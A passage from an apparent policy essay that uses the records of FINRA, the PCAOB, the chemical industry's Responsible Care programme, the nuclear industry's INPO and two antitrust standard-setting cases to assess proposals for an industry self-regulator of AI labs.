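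Price data alone could not settle the argument, but the SEC could demand other evidence. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and took testimony from traders and NASD officials. They found that dealers who narrowed a spread sometimes faced harassment, and that other dealers refused to trade with them. The Justice Department investigated separately and found no express agreement among all the dealers. The SEC concluded that the convention harmed investors whether or not anyone had expressly agreed to it.

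The NASD had known about the practice for years. In June 1990, at a Trading Committee meeting that NASD staff attended, one member described it as an "ethic" of the market. Two others said anyone who tried to narrow a spread would be phoned and asked why. The committee decided to leave the matter to a trade association. In June 1992, a senior NASD executive wrote a memo that described the missing prices and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. The memo went to the NASD's executive management, which did not investigate.

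Under Carpenter and Moss's approach, this would be strong evidence of capture, since the NASD knew of a likely violation, had the power to act and did nothing. The NASD was also strict with firms that the market makers disliked. They included small firms that made heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, which obliged market makers to trade at their quoted prices. From 1993 the NASD's New York district committee, made up largely of people from market-making firms, delayed these small firms' applications and imposed conditions that were not in the rules. A staff shortage might explain why the NASD was lenient with the market makers, but not why it was strict with their rivals.

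The NASD's structure made this easy. Member firms always had a majority on its board, and committees of members decided whom to admit and whom to punish. The NASD also owned Nasdaq, which created another conflict of interest. According to the SEC, the NASD worried about wide spreads mainly because they might drive companies to move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange, and it paid too little attention to what investors were losing.

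The SEC had supervised the NASD throughout. In 1963, SEC staff had found similar practices in over-the-counter markets, including dealers who ignored their quoted prices and committees that set wide spreads. Yet the SEC opened a formal inquiry only in autumn 1994, after the two professors' study, several lawsuits and press reports. In its 1996 report, the SEC acknowledged that it, too, was responsible for preventing such conduct.

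Once the SEC acted, however, it could force changes that critics of a voluntary body can only request. It censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD gave its board a non-industry majority and moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the one that ran Nasdaq. It also agreed to have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary cases and to spend an extra $100 million over five years, mostly on surveillance and enforcement. The NASD later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

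### The later record

The reforms removed the clearest conflicts, but critics still accuse FINRA of going easy on large firms. Its own figures roughly show how often it punishes anyone. The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 with its annual report for 2025. The first row includes disgorgement, the profit an offender has to give up.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
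|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Repayments ordered to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

These totals depend heavily on a few large cases and, as FINRA points out, leave out the many investigations it settles informally. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* gives several innocent reasons for the fall: rising share prices lead to fewer complaints, there are fewer firms to police, and FINRA now prefers to have firms correct less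 serious faults instead of punishing them.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks the fines are too low. Kahn quotes his view that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". Bennett's opinion carries weight because he knew the cases from the inside, but it is not a measurement. The sums make it plausible. In 2025 FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines, while its board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms. Its yearly rebates never exceeded $20 million between 2007 and 2014.

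FINRA paid the rebates because trading and the industry's income had both been higher than it expected, and it aims to break even over time. The money did not come from fines, and the firms that paid the most in fines did not necessarily get the most back. But FINRA also lists investing in its operations among the possible uses of a surplus, so the board could have spent more of the money on examiners. Instead, FINRA offered staff a voluntary buyout in 2025 and planned to cut operating expenses by roughly 10% in 2026.

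FINRA's published answer on fines mainly addresses the opposite complaint, that it punishes firms to raise money. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* says that FINRA sets no target for fines, assumes in its operating budget that it will collect none, and does not base anyone's pay on them. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports a long-standing complaint from small firms that FINRA picks on them because they lack the resources to fight back. That complaint is compatible with Bennett's, because a case against a small firm costs less to win and a given fine hurts the firm more.

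In June 2026 FINRA published a review of its enforcement programme. In response, its chief executive said that staff should seek the right outcome in each case without regard to case numbers or fine totals (FINRA, 2026). He also wanted them to consider whether an unclear rule called for new guidance instead of punishment. Both are sensible instructions to an investigator, but they make it harder for an outsider to tell whether FINRA has become more careful or more lenient.

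A better measure is how brokers and advisers behave. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that the share was more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them, which undid part of the punishment.

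FINRA can stop this by barring a person from the industry, but it bars only about 200 people a year. If 7% of today's 630,000 registered people had a record, that would be about 44,000 people. Most of those records would not justify a lifetime ban, and a record may stem from one customer dispute that a firm settled. FINRA also deserves some credit for the research, because Egan and colleagues used the disciplinary histories it publishes on BrokerCheck, its public database. Investors can look up an adviser there, but many evidently don't, or firms would find it harder to employ people with bad records.

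### A rule that named nobody

In 2021 FINRA adopted Rule 4111, which is aimed at firms that hire many such people. Each year it calculates which firms have unusually many disciplinary and similar events for their size. It then examines those firms and can designate the worst as "restricted". A restricted firm may have to set aside a deposit that it cannot spend without permission. From June 2023 FINRA could also publish the designation on BrokerCheck, so that investors would see it.

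A year later no firm had the label. SLCG Economic Consulting searched the database and identified at least 13 firms that it thought should have had the label. SLCG works for lawyers in disputes between investors and brokers, so it has an interest in finding bad firms. It also could see only public information.

FINRA would not say whether it had restricted any firms. Its spokesperson told Rozen, in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*, that the process "is ongoing". FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the yearly calculation is only the first step and that a firm can exceed the thresholds without being restricted. FINRA had also predicted in *Regulatory Notice 21-34* that the prospect of a deposit would change firms' behaviour, so an empty list of restricted firms would be a success if the threat alone had worked.

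That explanation would be more convincing if FINRA published how many firms met the first test each year and why it released them. FINRA estimated that 45 firms would have met the test in 2019, 40 of them small and none large. So even if FINRA applied the rule vigorously, the rule would do little about misconduct at the biggest firms, where Egan and colleagues found some of the highest rates.

### Madoff and Stanford

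Two frauds tested both FINRA and its supervisor, the SEC. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Madoff had once chaired Nasdaq, and his brokerage firm had belonged to the NASD for decades. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud of about $7 billion, in which his US brokerage firm sold certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua.

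A committee appointed by FINRA's board reported on both cases in 2009. It found that at least five sources had warned the NASD between 2003 and 2005 that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. The NASD did not investigate the suspected fraud, partly because its staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities. On Madoff, the committee said that examiners had come across facts worth pursuing, but the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, over which FINRA had no legal authority.

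The SEC did have that authority and did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never verified his trades with an outside party. Staff in its Fort Worth office had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. These failures are poor evidence that a government agency would have done better than a private body. They show that when two regulators share a field, each can leave a difficult case to the other. The gap at FINRA was in the law, which gave it authority over brokers and left advisers to the SEC.

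### The auditors' new regulator

US auditors had a weaker arrangement than the brokers until 2002. Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work under a programme run by their professional institute. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the firms, monitored the programme. In 2000 the board began to review whether the firms were staying independent of their clients, and the section of the institute that funded it refused to pay for the reviews. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Enron's auditor Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its competitor Deloitte.

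Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that inspects audit firms and can punish them. Audit firms cannot cut off its funding, because most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies. But the SEC approves its budget and rules. For 2026, the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget to $362.1 million. It also cut the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other members' pay by 42%, to about $317,000 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

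Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, gave his reasons in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026). He called the fee in effect a tax on public companies and brokers, and argued that the SEC must check a board with so much authority over audit firms. His view was not new, since he had voted against the board's budget in 2007 over salaries. He also said the board's mission remained crucial and asked it for a long-term plan.

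Francine McKenna was among the observers who expected the cut to reduce enforcement. After a clause that would have folded the board into the SEC failed in 2025, she told CFO Dive that the budget was another way to weaken the board. Her prediction still needs to be checked against the board's inspections and penalties from 2026 onward. But the SEC cut the budget without a change in the law, and a future SEC with different views could restore the money the same way.

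The pay cut bears on the argument that a private body can hire experts whom the government cannot afford. Congress made the PCAOB private, which let it pay more than the civil service, but its supervisor still cut its members' pay because Atkins thought it should reflect "the ethos of public service". The supervisor of an AI regulator could cut engineers' salaries too if it had similar budget powers. Thomas's charge on computing power would protect the regulator from its members, but not from its supervisor.

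### How much power a private body may have

US courts are still deciding how much government work Congress can hand to a private organisation. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help to enforce the law only if a government agency supervises it and has the final say. Firms that FINRA has punished have argued that it is supervised too little to meet this test. They have also argued that it should be treated as part of the government, which would make it subject to the Constitution's rules on who appoints and dismisses officials.

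Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, brought the main case after FINRA tried to expel it through an expedited procedure that would have put the expulsion into effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably succeed on this point, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business at once, and winning before the SEC later would not bring the business back.

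The court left FINRA's other powers in place. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* reports that one judge wanted to go further, objecting that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the same day FINRA moved to propose a rule that would delay every expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it. In April 2026 a district judge dismissed most of the remaining claims by Alpine and another firm, Scottsdale Capital Advisors. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she held their claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court.

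The jury question may be the more serious threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that anyone the SEC accuses of fraud is entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks a financial penalty. In March 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled against Eric Smith, whom FINRA had barred for life and ordered to repay more than $130,000, because he had not raised the jury argument before the SEC. But the majority suggested that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. Days later two more firms sued in Delaware. They say that FINRA's accusations cost them business before any hearing, and that FINRA told Nasdaq not to approve share offerings they were handling.

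Judge Murphy, one of the judges in Smith's case, asked whether compulsory membership was part of the problem. When brokers could choose whether to join an exchange, they had arguably accepted its private hearings. Since 1983 they have had to join a regulator to work. By this reasoning a voluntary body such as SAFA would be legally safer than Thomas's SRO, because no lab would have to give up a jury trial to do business. But the same voluntary membership would leave SAFA unable to bind a lab that wants to leave.

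Thomas argues that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a private board would be harder for a president to purge than a government agency. The PCAOB is also a private corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down the rule that had protected them from dismissal. The SEC can now dismiss them at will, and if Thomas reads *Slaughter* correctly, a president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners. FINRA's governors are further from presidential control because member firms and the board itself choose them. But a president who controls the SEC can still influence FINRA's rules, and could influence an AI regulator's rules in the same way through its supervisor.

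The Alpine ruling matters most for the power to stop a release. Thomas's SRO could keep a model off the market, and the body Hassabis proposes eventually could too. A delay of a few days is less final than expulsion from an industry, but a lab could argue that months off the market would do damage no later appeal could repair, and ask a court to make the SRO wait for its supervisor's review. The supervisor would then need enough testers of its own to judge the danger quickly. Such people are hard to hire into government, which is one of the main reasons for proposing a private body.

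## Do hazardous industries police themselves? Chemicals and nuclear power

When FINRA and the SEC missed the Madoff fraud, investors lost money. The AI proposals mainly address greater dangers, such as biological weapons. Two American industries have long run private safety programmes meant to prevent mass deaths. Chemical makers adopted theirs after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Nuclear operators founded theirs after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. For years the chemical makers graded themselves, while the nuclear operators sent inspectors into one another's plants.

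### What the chemical makers promised

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other hazardous industries after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The members of the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

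The companies wanted to repair their reputation as well as make their plants safer. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In industry polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

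Responsible Care had six codes, with more than 100 practices on process safety, pollution, emergency planning and other subjects. The codes specified the procedures a company should have, but not the results it should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

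Such a programme invites free riding, in which companies benefit from others' efforts without contributing. Suppose a company spends $10 million on cleaner equipment, and the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $100,000 to each of the association's 180 members. Together the members gain $18 million, but the company that paid gets back only $100,000, so each company would rather the others spent the money. A very large company with a famous name, such as DuPont, may gain enough to pay anyway.

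Members of the programme can also free ride. A company with a poor record may join to hide among cleaner ones, or a member may relax once membership has satisfied its critics. Both depend on outsiders being unable to tell good members from bad. The association relied on peer pressure to prevent free riding, and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press the laggards. But it learned who the laggards were mainly from the companies' own reports.

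### Members' pollution and accidents

King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which US factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Programme members owned roughly a third of the facilities.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size would emit in each year and each branch of the industry. A facility's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions.

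Companies whose facilities were dirtier than others in the same branch were more likely to be members, as were large, well-known companies and those that focused on chemicals. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that estimate depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

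The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Improvement sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped outsiders more than members, by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. Lenox mainly credited public pressure and more efficient production for the industry's progress, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

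Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Companies also chose whether to join, and if those that joined were the ones that found it hardest to cut pollution, the programme would look less effective than it was.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by using facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. Pressure from regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join but would not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Researchers can therefore compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants of non-members, with less risk that Dow's reasons for joining distort the result. The method assumes that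 the New Jersey engineers do not pass on cleaner techniques to Louisiana, which is a strong assumption about a large company.

The 2013 study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than non-members' comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled about four years of progress. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7% to 9% in some estimates. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that members did better than non-members. Other voluntary pollution programmes may have worked, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate in which some researchers find such programmes quite effective.

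The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. The accidents were ones that caused at least one death or three hospitalisations, according to a presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Membership reduced them by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched plants on their likelihood of belonging to a member company, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same.

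One possible reason for the difference is that much of the harm from an accident falls on the company, through a damaged plant, lost production and injured staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company therefore gains more from following advice that prevents accidents than from cutting emissions. On this view, Responsible Care worked when it showed companies how to do something already in their interest, and failed when it asked them to spend money for other people's benefit. Neither result shows whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely, because such disasters are too rare to appear in 14 years of American data.

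The association later tightened the programme. By October 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to a Duke Chronicle reply to the research. From 2005 every member had to have an independent certifier, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme.

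Requiring an outside certifier stops companies from taking part on their word alone. But a certifier who checks only that a company has the right procedures could still pass one whose pollution is rising. If the company also chooses and pays the certifier, it can look for a lenient one, as companies can in forestry.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island recommended strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

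On paper, INPO is much less independent than FINRA. Its board consists entirely of executives from the companies that own the plants, and each company pays according to how many reactors it has. Its 2010 budget was $99 million. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, INPO was by then inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third joined for that inspection only. None of the temporary inspectors could come from the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and up to two weeks writing and reviewing its report. It watched the operators at work and tested them in a simulator.

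INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it in that meeting. Roughly 40% of plants got a 1, and INPO congratulated them at a dinner for all attendees. The public never saw the grades. When inspectors found a lesson that other plants could use, INPO shared it without naming the plant it came from.

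The grades also affected the price of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the plant owners jointly own, covers damage and loss of power at their sites. It could see the grades and charged the best plants lower premiums. An owner that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever left.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stood behind both. It inspects the plants itself and can order one to close, but it does not approve INPO's rules the way the SEC approves FINRA's. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

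### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, INPO's president, recounted the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

INPO's inspectors reported declining performance at the plant in December 1984, and a year later they gave it a 5. Pate told the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low", but the managers were defensive when INPO presented its findings. After another inspection in October 1986, INPO improved the grade to 4.

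On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close because operators were reportedly sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional, and they went to the NRC when they could not get the managers to act. In later interviews with the company, staff alleged video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

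The Deepwater Horizon commission says that INPO's concerns prompted Peach Bottom's closure, but Pate's letter attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators and credits the engineers with blowing the whistle. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. If that rule existed in the 1980s, INPO did not enforce it, because the plant ran for more than a year after its first 5. The insurer NEIL had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company's plants, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL before the closure.

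INPO had more influence afterwards. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and reorganised its management. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed, and in September INPO again rated Peach Bottom 5. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, Philadelphia Electric's chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised.

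In his January letter, Pate complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at head office had been held accountable for the failure. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The company had a new chairman and chief executive, Joseph Paquette, by the time the NRC held a hearing on its recovery. The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The closure had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

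INPO identified the problem more than two years before the plant closed, but could not make the managers fix it while its criticism was private. Its criticism had far more influence once the plant was closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when it tipped to one side. They found a hole in the steel around it. Cooling water had leaked through the crack, and boric acid in the water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner was still holding in the coolant, and it was not designed for that.

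Engineers had seen such cracks in a French reactor in 1991. In 1993 groups representing reactor owners assured the NRC that routine inspections would catch any leak before it seriously damaged the lid, and the NRC agreed. After worse cracks appeared at another American plant in 2001, the NRC asked the plants at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant, but then let it run until 16 February 2002.

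The NRC's own investigators concluded in the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* that the damage was preventable, and blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for not following up on what they already knew. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC's oversight had not accurately shown how safe the plant was, and that its process for deciding to allow the delay was not credible.

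INPO did not make up for the regulator's failure. In 1993, nine years before workers found the hole, the NRC compared its own assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found that they generally agreed. That comparison is little evidence of what INPO's inspectors saw later. But two inspectors are most useful when they are likely to make different mistakes, and on the nozzles the NRC had relied on the industry's own analysis. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported in 2011 that no plant had received a 5, INPO's lowest grade, since the late 1980s, so Davis-Besse did not receive one in the ten years before workers found the hole. Because the grades are confidential, outsiders cannot check how highly INPO had rated the plant before 2002.

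### Better figures, but no comparison

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports the figures on the industry's improvement that INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, gave the Deepwater Horizon commission in August 2010. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

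These are large improvements, but they do not show how much INPO contributed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm joins a self-regulation programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare with. Federal oversight also changed after Three Mile Island. Operators gained decades of experience with the same reactors, and they had a commercial reason to improve because an idle reactor earns nothing.

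Output is also a poor measure of safety. A plant that postpones an inspection produces more electricity in the meantime, as Davis-Besse did while its lid was corroding. Radiation exposure is a better measure, but it reflects daily work more than the chance of a meltdown.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has sometimes accused INPO and the NRC of not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The evidence on INPO is therefore weaker than that on Responsible Care, even though INPO's methods look much stronger.

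### Why the nuclear operators went further

Nuclear operators had more to lose from one another's mistakes than chemical companies did. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, which hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. Bhopal damaged the reputation of every chemical company, but it did not stop the others from building plants. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect an industry's reputation by changing public perception instead of the industry's conduct. How much AI labs have to lose from one another's mistakes depends on how far the public and lawmakers would blame all of them for one lab's accident.

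Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear operators, so a company that lent engineers to a struggling plant was unlikely to lose customers by doing so. Chemical companies compete with one another, and antitrust law often limits how far an industry association can punish its members. Michael Bromwich, who became the US regulator of offshore drilling after the Gulf spill, expected similar trouble with an oil-industry version of INPO, because companies might not want rivals' inspectors to see their technology.

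NEIL made the operators' shared risk financial. Plant owners insure one another through it, so careless management at one plant can cost them all money, and a good grade cuts a plant's premium. King and Lenox describe no such arrangement in Responsible Care.

INPO also stayed out of lobbying, and Ellis said it could not legally lobby for the industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, by contrast, ran Responsible Care while defending its members against regulation. The Deepwater Horizon commission found the same conflict at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote drilling standards and was also the oil industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already meet.

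Comparing two programmes cannot show which of these differences mattered most. But at Peach Bottom the owner faced little competition, its insurer had access to INPO's reports, and it had strong reason to remember Three Mile Island, yet its managers still resisted until the NRC closed the plant.

Offshore drilling also suggests that regulators matter. Between 2004 and 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had required companies to show the regulator that their rigs were safe, while the American Petroleum Institute had resisted a similar rule in the United States for years. Working practices also differed, but the companies evidently knew how to run safer rigs than the ones they ran in the Gulf.

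## Do established firms use such bodies to keep rivals out?

The American Petroleum Institute's safety standards came to require little that most oil companies were not already doing. An established company can also gain from a strict standard if its rivals find it harder to meet. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, companies had used a private safety code against a competitor's product.

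### A letter about boilers

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the US market for these devices for decades when a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, and the delay kept the device from cutting off the fuel when there was still enough water. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over a Brooklyn gas company that had bought from M&M for years.

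The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with over 90,000 members, wrote a boiler safety code that 46 states adopted. Volunteers from industry and government did much of ASME's work. John James, a vice president of M&M, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the rules on heating boilers. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought M&M within the year. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes what the two men did.

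1. James, Hardin and other M&M officials met and decided to ask ASME whether a device with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped to word the question so that the answer would be no.
2. Another M&M vice president sent the letter. An ASME employee passed it to Hardin, as the usual procedure required.
3. Hardin wrote the answer himself. By treating it as "unofficial", he avoided having to consult the rest of the subcommittee.
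4. The employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. It warned that a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level.
5. M&M told its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

The warning was misleading, because a device placed high enough would cut off the fuel in time even with a delay. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays. But it added a caution that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. ASME investigated in 1974 and cleared everyone, without discovering that James had helped to write the question. His part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued a few months later, and before the trial it sold for salvage value everything it owned except the lawsuit.

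The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, lets victims recover three times their losses. According to the Second Circuit's *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Society of Mechanical Engineers*, the jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 that M&M and the insurer had paid to settle, then tripled the remaining $2.5 million, so ASME owed $7.5 million. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount, and the parties eventually settled for $4.75 million.

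In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Five of the six justices held that a standard setter is liable when people who appear to speak for it break antitrust law, even if it did not approve their conduct and gained nothing from it. Otherwise, they reasoned, such a body could protect itself by not finding out what its volunteers were doing. The sixth, Chief Justice Warren Burger, ruled against ASME only because the jury had found that it ratified the conduct. The dissenters objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about this code alone, and that one dishonest answer could now ruin a nonprofit. They feared that ASME would stop answering. But by then ASME had responded to the affair by publishing its answers, which made errors easier to spot.

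An M&M memo from November 1973 suggests that the letter was part of a wider strategy. In it, an executive recommended keeping James because he was skilled at getting code-writing bodies to "legislate" in favour of M&M's products, and linked this to a market share of over 70%. The executive may have exaggerated a colleague's usefulness, but companies rarely put in writing that they want to use such bodies to favour their own products.

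### A packed meeting

The National Electrical Code covers conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building's walls. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, and many insurers, inspectors and contractors reject products that do not comply with it. In 1980 almost all conduit was steel. Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit, which it said was easier to bend and cheaper to install. It asked the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, to approve the product. There was some scientific reason to fear that the plastic would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

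After one of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, it needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting to pass. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

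A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, which were tripled to $11.4 million.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied argued that it was in effect lobbying lawmakers, since governments routinely adopted the code, and US antitrust law does not punish companies for lobbying. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. The majority held that a company that has a financial interest in a private standard and helps to decide it can be liable for the harm the standard does in the market. Following the body's rules is not enough to protect the company if those rules don't prevent biased voting. Companies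 may still give the body accurate evidence and lobby governments together.

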